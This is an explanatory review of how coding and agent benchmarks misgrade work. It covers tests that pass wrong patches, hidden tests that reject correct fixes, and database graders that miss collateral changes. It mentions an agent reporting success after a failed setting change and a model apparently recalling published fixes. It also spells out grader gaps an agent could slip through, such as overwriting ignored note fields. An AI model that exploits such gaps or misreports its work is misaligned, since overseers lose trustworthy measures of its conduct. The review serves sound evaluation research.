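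2. The model writes patches that are subtly wrong but pass the original tests. A panel of three models votes on whether each one is relevant to the issue and really behaves differently from the human fix. For each wrong patch that the tests from the first stage still accept, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it.

In one invented example, a file format marks missing data with "NO", in any mixture of upper and lower case. A patch recognizes "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passes the original tests because they use only the first two forms.

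The researchers ran the new tests on the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked submissions to SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, across 251 tasks. All 30 submissions changed rank. The top submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

Most of this effect came from asking a strong model for more tests. The first batch of these tests, written before any analysis of untested lines and before the invented patches, caught agent patches on 190 tasks. Analysing untested lines raised this to 198, and the invented patches accounted for the remaining 53.

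The number of rank changes is a poor measure of how much a grader has changed. When the researchers ran UTBoost's older tests on the same 11,041 patches, the tests rejected only 105 and lowered scores by an average of 0.7 points, but 24 of the 30 submissions still changed rank. Many submissions are tied or separated by only one or two tasks, so even a small correction reorders them. The SWE-ABS tests moved some submissions much further, with one rising and another falling by 11 places.

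Harder tasks do not necessarily have stronger tests. The researchers also tried their method on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best agent at the time solved 45.9% of tasks. The new tests caught wrong patches on 97 of them. This share is higher than on Verified, but the comparison is slightly unfair because the Pro sample includes only tasks that some agent had passed.

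### Tests written for the benchmark

Benchmark makers can write their own tests, as Terminal-Bench's makers do, instead of borrowing them from old pull requests. Zhang and colleagues damaged the reference solutions of 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, for example by cutting the solution script short or changing a number in an output file. The tests accepted 44 of the 133 damaged versions. Some of those 44 may still do what the task asks, so at most 44 were false passes. The researchers still report that these tests accept wrong solutions more often than they reject correct ones.

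The researchers also tried damaged solutions on the borrowed tests in SWE-bench Verified. They took the human fixes for 140 tasks and deleted one added line from each of the 131 where this was possible. Excluding two tasks whose verdicts varied between runs, the official tests rejected every damaged patch. This does not show that borrowed tests are better in general, because the damage was different. Deleting a line of code can stop the program from running, whereas changing one number in an output file leaves the rest of the work intact. The developers also wrote these tests specifically for that fix, so the tests ought to fail when part of it is missing. They are less reliable for a patch that solves the problem another way, as in the seaborn example.

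People who write tests for a new benchmark face much the same difficulty as the original developers. They usually have one solution in mind. A long task has many separate requirements, and if the test writers forget one, an agent can leave out that part of the work and still pass.

Reviewers do not reliably find these omissions. OpenAI had 93 developers screen tasks for SWE-bench Verified, but UTBoost still found 26 tasks with inadequate tests among the 500 they kept. According to Yu and colleagues, the screening was mainly meant to remove vague issues and tests that were too specific or unrelated to the issue. A missing test is also harder to notice than a bad one, because the reviewer has to imagine a wrong patch that would pass.

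### Whether the added tests are right

A correct patch can fail a new test if the test is wrong. A language model wrote the tests in all three studies. PatchDiff and SWE-ABS also give the model the human fix, so its tests can require incidental details of that fix. Developers' tests can have the same fault, which Aggarwal and Hu call overspecification.

Pytest, a tool for running tests, crashed when it tried to display certain binary values. The human fix displays them safely and also limits the text to 42 characters, although the issue does not mention a limit. One of the tests added by SWE-ABS enforced that limit, so it rejected correct patches that used a different length.

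All three teams checked by hand, but they checked different things.

| Study | What the researchers read | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, UTBoost | Cases where an agent's patch and the human fix gave different results | 26 tasks in Verified with inadequate tests |
| Wang and colleagues, PatchDiff | 77 of the 260 divergent patches | 22 wrong, 4 correct, 51 undecided |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS | The added tests for all 500 tasks | 53 tasks with over-strict tests, which they repaired |

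Wang and colleagues also ran each new test 20 times on both patches. They kept it only if it passed every time under one patch and failed at least once under the other. This removes many tests that fail at random, but it would not remove a test that is consistently wrong. Two of the four correct patches in their sample had failed tests with invalid inputs.

The results for SWE-ABS include the repairs to the 53 tasks. Leaving those tasks out reduces the rejections from 2,184 to 1,683 and the rank changes from 30 to 25. Those 53 tasks, about a tenth of the total, account for nearly a quarter of the rejections. A reader who does not trust the repairs can use the lower count, which is about 15% of the 11,041 patches.

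The researchers also read 100 of the rejected patches to classify their errors. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which suggests that most rejections were deserved. But the published categories include none for a patch that was correct or impossible to judge.

That omission matters because Wang and colleagues could not judge two-thirds of the divergent patches they read. Some of the SWE-ABS rejections are probably just as uncertain. In one Django task, the issue asks the program to pass a database password through an environment variable, which has to be text. The human fix converts the password to text first. Agents submitted 25 patches that skip the conversion, and these work as long as the password is already text. The SWE-ABS tests use an integer password and reject all 25. Yu and colleagues count this as a missed requirement, but their summary of the issue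 does not mention non-text passwords. A maintainer might want the conversion, or might reasonably say that passwords should already be text.

The 11% from PatchDiff is therefore the more cautious estimate of how many passing patches are wrong, because it is based on patches that a person judged certainly wrong or that failed the developers' own tests. But it covers only three agents and depends on a small sample. The 20% from SWE-ABS covers many more patches and stronger agents, but it probably counts some patches as wrong that differ from the human fix only in ways the issue allows. Either figure could also be too low, because a wrong patch that passes both the original and the added tests still counts as correct.

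## When hidden tests reject correct code

Overspecified tests, such as the added pytest test with its 42-character limit, reject patches that do everything the issue asks. Tests that developers wrote for their own fixes can also be overspecified, and several audits have measured how often this happens.

### Narrow tests and wide tests

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) divides most of these faults into two kinds. A narrow test requires the fix to be written in one particular way. A wide test checks for functionality that isn't in the task description.

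OpenAI's example of a narrow test is pylint-4551, a task about a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes. The agent has to make the tool read type hints, so that an argument declared as text appears as "a : String" in the diagram. The developers' fix added a function called get_annotation, which the hidden tests import by name even though it isn't named in the issue given to the agent. If an agent put the same logic in a function with another name, it could produce the right diagrams, but Python would stop with an import error before running any test in the file.

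The task sympy-18199, for example, has wide tests. SymPy's function nthroot_mod finds values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, it misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For instance, it should return 0 for n = 5, a = 17 × 17 and p = 17, but doesn't. The developers fixed this in the same pull request as two other issues. The task description covers only this issue, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

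One test can have both faults. In scikit-learn-14520, a task from the original SWE-bench, a user reports that a function ignores its "copy" parameter and asks whether he is missing something. The hidden test requires the function to warn, in exact words, that the parameter is deprecated. The issue does not request a warning, and the developers settled the wording in a discussion the agent cannot see.

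### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a screening in which three developers rated each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks from 0 to 3 for vague issue text and for tests that reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 from any developer excluded the task. They flagged the tests in 61.1% of tasks and the issue text in 38.3%, and the screening removed 68.3% of tasks overall. OpenAI thought at the time that the screening was probably overzealous.

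The screening still missed many faulty tasks. By February 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Another team checked every problem they reported.

They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. Narrow tests affected 35.5% (49 tasks) and wide tests 18.8% (26 tasks). The remaining 5.1% (7 tasks) had various other problems. OpenAI's summary describes all 82 as having tests that reject correct work, but the breakdown clearly supports this only for the 75 with narrow or wide tests.

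The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI chose because o3 kept failing them, and overspecified tests are one reason a capable model would fail. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The finding gives no direct evidence about the other 362, some of which may also have overspecified tests that o3 passed because its usual choices matched the developers'.

Agents can pass some flawed tasks. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, lists a self-reported score of 95.0% on Verified for Claude Fable 5. By that score, the model failed only 25 of the 500 tasks, so it passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones. An agent can guess the missing detail, infer it from similar code in the repository, or remember the published fix. OpenAI suspected that GPT-5.2 had remembered fixes when it solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible.

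### SWE-bench Pro and its repairs

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February, then withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. Investigator agents then studied each flagged task in its repository, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and marked 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarizes the two results as about 30%.

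This 30% includes more than false failures. Some of the tests it counts cover too little of the requested feature, which causes false passes. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review for 4.1%. The figure also includes misleading descriptions, as in an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, where the description asks for one space and the hidden test expects two. The 30% could also be too low, because the 445 tasks that the filter let through received no deeper review.

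In this audit OpenAI renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". Under the second new name, the fault is in the description rather than the test. Both views are reasonable, because the SymPy task would be fair if its description covered all three issues or if its tests covered only one.

Two teams have since repaired the benchmark. According to Aggarwal and Hu, SWE-Bench Pro Verified revised 102 tasks from a list of publicly reported problems, 75 of them because of narrow tests. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642.

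These 480 tasks are two-thirds of the benchmark, far more than OpenAI's 30%. Much of the difference comes from 247 tasks with faults in the grading scripts or the software environment. Some scripts ran a whole repository's tests and used up the memory. Excluding those 247 tasks and 21 miscellaneous cases leaves 212 tasks with a fault in the description or the tests. That is 29% of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two teams may not have picked the same tasks.

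In 141 of the 212, the tests required something that the description never stated. In one task, the agent must make vuls, a security scanner, list the applications on a Mac. If the scanner cannot read an application's name, the hidden test requires it to use the folder name without the ending ".app". The description did not mention removing the ending, and agents that reported "Sample.app" failed. After Dan and colleagues added the missing rule to the description, five systems solved the task, which no agent had solved in their earlier runs.

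### The Spec-Test Coverage Gap

Reviews by panels of engineers are expensive to repeat for every benchmark, so Aggarwal and Hu tested whether language models could find overspecified tests by reading the task. Their Spec-Test Coverage Gap scores, from 1 to 4, how far the tests go beyond the information available to the agent. The model considers hypothetical competent developers who work in the repository and have read the description, but haven't seen the tests or the original fix. It judges whether every correct fix they write would pass. The table shortens the examples in the model's prompt.

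| Score | What the tests check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The described behaviour, almost word for word | The issue reports that clearing a queue leaves items behind. The test clears a queue and checks that it is empty. |
| 2 | Only what a careful reader would infer | The issue reports that a function rounds 2.5 wrongly. The test also tries −2.5. |
| 3 | One valid choice among several | The issue asks for a clear error message. The test requires one exact wording. |
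| 4 | How the developer wrote the fix | The issue reports a crash when saving a user. The test calls a private function directly and expects it to replace an emoji with "?". |

Two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, score each task separately. They read the description and the tests, but not the repository or the human fix. A score of 3 or 4 means the judge considers the task overspecified, and the study flags a task only if both judges give it at least 3.

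To measure the judges' accuracy, the researchers used tasks already known to be overspecified or sound. The overspecified tasks were those that all three of OpenAI's 2024 annotators had marked as likely to reject valid fixes, and Pro tasks that SWE-Bench Pro Verified had repaired for narrow tests. The sound tasks were those that all three annotators had cleared and that nearly every leading agent solved, with varying patches. The researchers refined the prompt on 138 of these tasks and measured accuracy on another 206. The judges flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and 4 of the 94 sound ones (4%). GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have flagged 18% of the sound tasks, so requiring the judges to agree removed most false alarms.

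The four remaining false alarms are debatable. In each case, both judges named a choice that the tests require but the issue doesn't specify, such as the order of a list. The judges may well be right under the score's definition, even though nearly all leading agents made the expected choice.

The judges flagged 117 of all 500 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 of all 731 in Pro (35%). OpenAI counted 82 in Verified, but it checked only tasks that o3 had difficulty solving. The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks in Verified and 88% of the others. Part of this gap exists because the judges flagged harder tasks more often, but it still exceeds 50 percentage points among tasks that OpenAI's annotators expected to take similar amounts of time.

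A low success rate still does not show that the failed patches were correct, since the judges may be detecting something else that makes a task hard. Aggarwal and Hu tested this by loosening the tests and grading old patches again:

1. They collected 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 submissions, covering 108 of the flagged tasks. Each patch failed at least one test of the requested fix but broke none of the tests for existing behaviour.
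2. Claude Opus 5.5 read the judges' findings and loosened only the requirements that the issue leaves open. It could also decline.
3. The researchers kept the new tests only if the unfixed code still failed, the human fix passed, and patches that had solved the original task still passed.
4. They ran the failed patches on the new tests.

Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so the researchers repeated the procedure on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged.

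| Tasks | What the model had to do | Failed patches that now passed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both judges | Loosen what the judges found, or decline | 61% |
| Flagged by both judges | Loosen what it found itself, or decline | 49% |
| Flagged by neither | Loosen one requirement, with no option to decline on the grounds that the tests were fine | 29% |
| Flagged by neither | Loosen what it found itself, or decline | 0%, because it declined every task |

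The 29% in the third row shows that a patch passing a loosened test may still be wrong. Five tasks produced most of these new passes. The researchers read a few patches from each and found that, in four of the five, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one, which the original test had covered and the loosened test did not.

Some flips are convincing. In django-11790, a login form should again limit the length of a username in its HTML. The hidden test requires the program to store the limit as the number 255, but some patches stored the text "255", which produces identical HTML. The loosened test checks the HTML and accepts both. The result for pylint-4661 is less clear. According to the issue, pylint should follow a standard that puts its data in one folder, but the hidden test requires a different folder. All of the top 30 submissions failed the original test and passed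 the loosened one. But the loosened test accepts almost any absolute path containing "pylint", including /tmp/pylint, which the issue does not support.

If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper limit. They also note that the model that loosened the tests was one of the two judges, so its agreement with the flags is not independent evidence. This especially weakens the contrast between 49% and 0%, because the same model selected which tasks to leave unchanged.

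The Pro figure is less certain than the Verified figure. The researchers had no Pro tasks known to be sound, so they could not measure false alarms there, and they did not rerun any Pro patches. On both benchmarks, the judges could not see the repository, where an existing convention might settle a detail that the issue leaves open. The known tasks were also clear cases, so the 89% and 4% may not hold for borderline ones.

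### Why a false failure is hard to prove

A single input can prove that tests passed a wrong patch, as one did for the seaborn patch. It is harder to prove that tests rejected a correct patch, because wrong patches fail too. Someone has to show that the rejected patch is correct, and the only standard is an informally written issue. The human fix can't be used as the standard, because the disputed detail comes from that fix.

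In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sought stronger evidence that tests reject correct code. They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 tasks for training coding agents. The tasks' tests come from pull requests, as in SWE-bench. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined every assertion in the tests that check the requested fix. When either model suspected that an assertion might reject correct work, each model's coding agent wrote an alternative fix, called a witness, that had to follow the issue but differ from the human fix in the suspect detail. The agent then ran the tests on its witness. The audit counted a false failure only if the tests rejected a witness and the agent that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the issue.

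One task concerns moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. According to the issue, removing a permission that does not exist should raise a ResourceNotFoundException but raises no error. Both witnesses raised that exception, but the test rejected them because it also requires the message "No policy is associated with the given resource."

The audit found such a test in 1,091 (55%) of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions the models judged. Both models confirmed 963 of these findings, and only one confirmed the other 128. In 810 tasks, the witnesses from both models failed the same test. The witnesses generally worked in other respects, with 98.3% passing every test of existing behaviour.

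Running a witness shows that the test depends on the suspect detail, but not that the witness is a reasonable fix. Two models disagreed about one task in a way that running more code would not settle. The issue reports that a function mishandles arrays with no dimensions, and the test also tries the plain integer 5. One model's answer was that the issue concerns only arrays. The other's was that the issue uses an integer to explain the bug's cause, so a fix that ignores integers is incomplete.

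Two of the researchers checked 45 suspect assertions without seeing the verdicts. They agreed that 33 test something that neither the issue nor the repository determines. This supports most of the verdicts but leaves about a quarter open to argument. Of 30 assertions that the models had not flagged, one researcher judged 3 to be undetermined and the other judged 1.

Overspecified tests were most common in the tasks that looked hardest. The researchers had a small model attempt each of 512 sampled tasks eight times. Of the tasks it never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes and that the researchers could not repair, compared with 20% of the tasks it solved at least once. A benchmark author who keeps only the tasks that models fail may therefore be selecting for faulty tests.

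These faults also affect what an agent learns. A pandas task asks for a warning that a certain kind of input is deprecated, but the hidden test passes only if the warning uses the developers' exact sentences. All eight patches in one group of training attempts added a warning. The two that reproduced the developers' wording received the reward, and four others failed only because of their wording. The researchers found that training on audited tasks raised scores by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with training on original tasks of similar difficulty. The audit replaced some tasks and repaired others, so the gain cannot be attributed to corrected tests alone.

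### Stating the missing requirement

The simplest repair is to add the missing detail to the description and leave the tests unchanged. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues required the description to state any new behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the human fix implements it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix, then wrote a solution from the revised description. The team accepted the revision only if that solution passed. A passing solution is stronger evidence than another reading of the text because it shows the description was enough for at least one person.

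The work took 23 engineers 404 hours, including time spent reviewing suspected faults. The team reports on a group of 27 repaired descriptions, 18 of which were for tasks that every agent had previously failed. After the repairs, all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18 tasks.

Some requirements cannot be stated without giving away the solution. If a test calls a private helper function, naming the function also tells the agent how to organize the fix. Dan and colleagues discarded such tasks. In SWE-Gym, Zhang, Xu and colleagues judged that changing the description could not repair 471 tasks, and only 184 of their 588 attempts at the rest passed all their checks. One successful repair had to name the function that the test calls, which also showed the agent where to make the fix. The small model solved that task in none of eight attempts before the repair and seven of eight after it,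 and some of that improvement may come from the hint.

### Testing behaviour instead of implementation

Loosening the test leaves the task description as the user wrote it. The test can check what the program does, as with the HTML in the Django example, instead of a value inside the program. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, includes a similar repair. One task's original tests accepted a description in one text format but also required the program to convert descriptions from another format to the first. The revised tests keep the check on the first format but relax the conversion requirement. Three Claude Opus patches that had failed then passed unchanged.

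A loosened test may also accept wrong code. Dan and colleagues refused to edit tests to match a description because doing so changes what the benchmark measures. Aggarwal and Hu's checks ensure that a loosened test still rejects the unfixed program, but a patch can be wrong in many other ways. A loosened test should therefore also be run against patches known to be wrong, such as the ones Yu and colleagues created for SWE-ABS, which takes more work than the small edit itself.

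### Writing the task and the test from one specification

A new benchmark can avoid much of this problem by deriving the task description and the tests from the same document. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) does this for 69 long programming tasks with 574 steps in total. In one task, the agent builds a Lua interpreter and upgrades it from version 5.1 to 5.5. The Lua specification defines the work, and the official test suites check it. Other tasks use release notes or recorded behaviour from an existing program.

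The instructions also state the interface the grader uses, such as a command line, an API or a file format. The grader tests behaviour only through that interface, so an agent can organize its code as it likes. Checks on the source code enforce only stated rules, such as which programming language to use. If pylint-4551 followed this approach, its tests would run the diagram tool on a sample class and look for "a : String" in the output.

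This method takes much more work than copying tests from a pull request. Zeng and colleagues prepared a reference solution for every step, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. Experienced engineers reviewed each task twice and, in the final round, compared every graded behaviour with the instructions and the specification. The method also requires an existing specification or working program. Many ordinary bug reports have neither, so a benchmark built only this way would leave out the vague requests that developers often have to interpret.

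## Checking databases: required changes and unrequested changes

An agent that cancels an order or books a meeting changes records in a database, and a grader can read those records directly. The grader has to check that the agent made every change the task asked for and no others. An unrequested change, such as a deleted coupon or a duplicate ticket, is called a collateral change. Graders differ mainly in how much of the database they search for them.

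### Three designs

A targeted assertion checks one named part of the database, such as the status of order 1001 in the refund task. These assertions are short and easy to understand, but the retail half of τ-bench has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, so a few assertions would leave nearly all of it unchecked.

A whole-state comparison checks the entire database against a target state. For each τ-bench task, Yao and colleagues list the database writes that a correct agent would make. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on making agent benchmarks broader and harder, describes the target state as the one these writes produce. The grader can replay the writes on a fresh copy of the data and compare the result with the database the agent left. This works in τ-bench because the tools are deterministic, so the same calls on the same data always give the same result.

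The third design computes what changed between the start and end of the run, then compares them with a list of permitted changes. Agent-Diff does this and fails a run if any change is not on the list.

AppWorld's hand-written assertions make some of the same checks. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to connect agents to business software, notes that AppWorld checks for both intended changes and unintended side effects. An assertion can require, for instance, that only the orders and gift cards have changed. AppWorld needs such checks because its agents write programs, and a loop with one wrong filter could change thousands of records. The average task takes 9.8 calls to the apps and about 50 lines of code, according to *ProST*.

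If no exceptions are allowed, the second and third designs are the same test, because two runs that start from identical data end in identical databases if and only if they made the same net changes. Neither design detects a change that the agent made and then reversed. The designs differ in how easily an author can permit harmless variation and in what the grader can report when a run fails.

### Agent-Diff's formulas

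Pysklo and colleagues save a copy of each table before the run (T_before) and after it (T_after). They define three sets of changes:

Δ_add = T_after \ T_before

Δ_del = T_before \ T_after

Δ_mod = {(x, x′) : x.pk = x′.pk and x ≠ x′}

The backslash means "in the first table but not in the second". The primary key, pk, is the field that identifies a record, such as an order number. The third set pairs the old and new versions of each record that kept its key but changed in some other field. A program has to compare primary keys in the first two formulas, because comparing entire records would also count an edited record as one addition and one deletion.

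The task's author describes the expected changes with assertions about this difference. Each assertion specifies the type of change, the table, conditions on the fields, and the number of matching changes. For the refund task, one assertion would require exactly one updated record in the orders table, with the number 1001 and the status "cancelled". The count prevents an agent from passing if it sends the same message twice when the task asks for one.

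Pysklo and colleagues then apply what they call a closed-world invariant. Let A(τ) be the assertions for task τ and F(τ) the fields the grader ignores, such as an automatic timestamp. Every change must either match an assertion in A(τ) or involve only fields in F(τ). A run that meets this condition is clean. The verdict is

Pass(τ) = clean(τ) × [every assertion in A(τ) holds],

where clean(τ) is 1 for a clean run and 0 otherwise, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true.

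Agent-Diff also reports a score with partial credit. A clean run earns one point for each assertion that holds, and a run with a collateral change earns nothing. The total score is the points earned divided by the number of assertions in all tasks. Suppose an agent meets both assertions in one task and seven of eight in another. If both runs are clean, it scores 9 out of 10 and passes one of the two tasks. If it also creates a stray label during the second task, the score falls to 2 out of 10, while the pass rate stays at 50%. The formula applies the same penalty to any collateral change, which seems right for deleting a colleague's files but harsh for a stray label.

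### The refund example under each design

Suppose the customer in the refund task has two gift cards and a coupon. She paid for order 1001 with card A, so the 80 dollars should go back to that card. The shop's system records when an order last changed, and the agent adds a short note to the order. The table shows the starting data and four possible final states.

| Record and field | Start | Correct, same as reference | Coupon deleted | Different note and time | Wrong card |
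|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1001, status | pending | cancelled | cancelled | cancelled | cancelled |
| Order 1001, note | empty | "Cancelled at customer's request" | "Cancelled at customer's request" | "Customer asked to cancel" | "Cancelled at customer's request" |
| Order 1001, last updated | 09:00 | 14:05 | 14:05 | 14:07 | 14:05 |
| Gift card A, balance | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Gift card B, balance | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 105 |
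| Coupon | present | present | missing | present | present |

The targeted grader makes two assertions, one about the order's status and one about card A's balance. The whole-state grader compares every field with the reference. The difference grader allows one update to order 1001 and one to card A, each with the correct new values, and ignores the note and the time of the last update.

| Grader | Correct | Coupon deleted | Different note and time | Wrong card |
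|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right verdict** | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Targeted assertions | pass | pass (false pass) | pass | fail |
| Whole-state comparison, no exceptions | pass | fail | fail (false failure) | fail |
| Difference with permitted changes | pass | fail | pass | fail |

The difference grader grades all four runs correctly because its author knew which fields could vary. A whole-state comparison that ignored the same two fields would too. If the difference grader didn't ignore those fields, it would also reject the run with the different note.

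Choosing the right record to check matters as much as choosing the grader's design. The targeted grader catches the wrong card only because it checks card A specifically. If it instead checked that the customer's gift cards together held 80 dollars more than before, it would pass that run.

The exemption for notes also creates a new false pass. An agent could write "Customer threatened staff, refuse future orders" on order 1001, and the difference grader would ignore it. Agent-Diff's rule, as stated, has a wider gap because it passes any change that involves only ignored fields, whichever record it is in. If the note is an ignored field, an agent could overwrite the notes on every order in the shop and still pass. A safer exemption would specify both the record and the field, so that it covered only the note on order 1001.

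A designer also has to decide whether to permit changes to a whole record or only to particular fields. A grader that permits any update to order 1001 that leaves its status as "cancelled" will pass an agent that also changes the delivery address, while one that permits only the status to change will fail that agent.

### Tasks with several correct results

Some requests allow more than one value for a field, but the check can't ignore the field because other values would still be wrong. One Agent-Diff task asks the agent to find a time on Saturday evening when a colleague is free and create an event then. If the colleague is free from six until nine, events at six and at seven could both be right. A whole-state comparison with one stored start time would reject one of them. An assertion can accept any start time within the free period, if its author thought to allow for this.

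Listing permitted changes one by one can also cause false failures. For example, creating a calendar might also create a second record that gives its owner access. If the test author lists only the calendar, the check treats the access record as an unexplained change and fails every correct run. Language models wrote Agent-Diff's assertions together with the task prompts and, for some tasks, the starting data. Pysklo and colleagues then had people check that the tasks could run and that agents could find the identifiers they needed. A test author can find missing entries by completing the task correctly and checking that every resulting change is either expected or harmless.

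### Whether τ-bench detects collateral changes

Pysklo and colleagues claim that τ-bench "checks only the target state" and not whether the agent also modified unrelated data. This conflicts with Yao and colleagues' definition, which requires the final database to be identical to the goal database. Under that definition, an agent that completed the return in their water-bottle task but also cancelled another customer's order would fail.

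The claim would be true of a grader that used only targeted assertions. Agent-Diff's real advantage over τ-bench is that test writers can permit some changes and forbid others, and its grader can list unexpected changes. A check that two databases are identical returns only yes or no, so it cannot by itself show whether the agent missed a change or made an extra one.

τ-bench also gives agents fewer opportunities for collateral changes. Yao and colleagues provide seven tools that write to the database in the retail tasks and six in the airline tasks. Agent-Diff's agents write their own code against 108 different operations in four services. A low rate of collateral changes in τ-bench might therefore say more about its tools than about the care an agent takes.

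Comparing the complete database can be too strict when a language model plays the customer. Suppose the model departs from its instructions and asks the agent to cancel a second order. An agent that complies will fail because the reference does not include that cancellation, even though the customer requested it and the shop's rules allow it.

### What a comparison has to ignore

Two correct runs rarely leave identical databases unless the designer removes every source of variation. Timestamps are the simplest source. A benchmark can freeze the clock, and τ-bench gives its airline agent a current time of 15:00 on 15 May 2024. Agent-Diff instead ignores named fields such as "updated_at". Ignoring every field that contains a time would let an agent pass after scheduling a meeting at the wrong hour, which matters for Agent-Diff because 60 of its 224 tasks concern a calendar. The check therefore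 has to ignore only the times that the system records automatically and still compare those that the agent chooses.

Generated identifiers are harder to handle because other records refer to them. Suppose the shop gives every refund a random number, and the agent refunds 80 dollars for order 1001 and 30 dollars for order 1002. Each order's payment record points to its refund by that number. The numbers will differ from those in the reference database, so a literal comparison fails every run. If the grader deletes the refund numbers before comparing, it also deletes the links, and it will pass a database in which the two payments point to each other's refunds. The grader has to pair each refund in the agent's database with one in the reference, then check that corresponding payments point to paired refunds.

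Sequential numbers aren't random, but they depend on the order of the agent's actions. If the reference refunds order 1001 first and the agent refunds order 1002 first, the two refunds' numbers will be swapped. The customer gets the same amount either way, so the grader should still pair the refunds by their contents.

Some applications also change records when an agent only reads them. Many mail programs, for example, mark a message as read once someone opens it. A strict comparison would fail an agent for opening a message it needed. Ignoring the "read" field would fix this, but it would also pass an agent that marked the whole inbox as read. A narrower exemption could cover only the messages the agent had a reason to open, although another agent might reasonably open different ones.

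A comparison also misses anything that the benchmark's copy of a service does not store. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications out of their replicas because the agent cannot see them, and they consider notifications irrelevant to grading. But notifications might matter to the people who receive them. If an agent creates an event with the wrong guests and then corrects the list, the final calendar could be right even though the real service would have sent invitations to the wrong people.

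### Free text in database fields

Some tools leave no room for different wording. The τ-bench tool for returning items takes an order number, a list of item numbers and a payment method, so two agents that make the same return write the same data. In many office tasks, the agent has to write a message, a ticket or a comment, so the wording can vary.

*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) is a benchmark of 420 tasks in a simulated company, with requests in Chinese. Each task belongs to one department, such as finance or human resources, and its database holds between 4,701 and 17,126 records. As in τ-bench, the grader replays a reference sequence of calls and compares the resulting database with the agent's. In 104 tasks the reference calls write free text, and a literal comparison would almost always reject the agent's version of it.

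For those tasks, the grader checks structure and text separately. It normalizes 24 named text fields and requires the rest of the database to match. A language model, qwen3-max, then judges the text. It accepts different wording but rejects invented facts, missing values, a changed intention, or text that leaves unclear which person or object it concerns. Liu and colleagues say this corrects false failures caused by harmless differences in wording and false passes where a write did not take effect.

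One of their cases shows why graders still need to check the text. The agent had to look up the contracts of three employees involved in a fraud investigation. If any expired before 31 December 2025, it had to file a high-priority ticket listing those employees in the description. One contract expired on 14 August 2025, another on 29 October 2025, and the third employee had no active contract. The agent decided that 29 October was later than 31 December, so it filed a ticket that left that employee out and included the one with no contract. A grader that ignored descriptions would have passed this ticket if its other fields were right.

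The evidence on the judge's accuracy is encouraging but indirect. Liu and colleagues report that qwen3-max agreed with people on 148 of 150 audited cases (98.7%), but those cases tested the judge that compares a run with the expected answer, and a judge could be better at that than at checking text in a database. They also graded the same saved runs with three different judges, three times each. The average score stayed between 66.97% and 67.26%, so the choice of judge hardly affects the average, although errors on individual tasks could still cancel out.

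Agent-Diff lets an author require that a text field contain a given substring. This avoids the need for a model judge but has the same weaknesses as substring matching in final answers. It works best for text that any correct message must include, such as a date or an order number.

### The setting stored as "False"

Normalization can also hide errors in the type of a value. In another OfficePrism task, an employee back from leave asks the agent to turn off her automatic email reply. The agent correctly picks her active mail account over an archived alias and calls the right tool, but it passes the text "False" instead of the boolean value False, the programming language's own value for "no". The tool accepts the call, and the agent reports success, quoting the returned record as proof. The automatic reply stays on because any non-empty text counts as true when a program tests it.

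Liu and colleagues argue that only a check that distinguishes types can catch this error. The answer looks right, the agent chose the right account, and no call failed. A database comparison catches the error if the grader compares the stored values directly, because the text "False" differs from the boolean False. If the grader first converts both values to text, they match and the run passes.

The typed comparison in WebArena Verified converts values to a common type before comparing them. This suits an answer that an agent reports, because the user learns the same total whichever type it has. But a stored setting controls how software behaves, so it must have the right type for the work to be correct.

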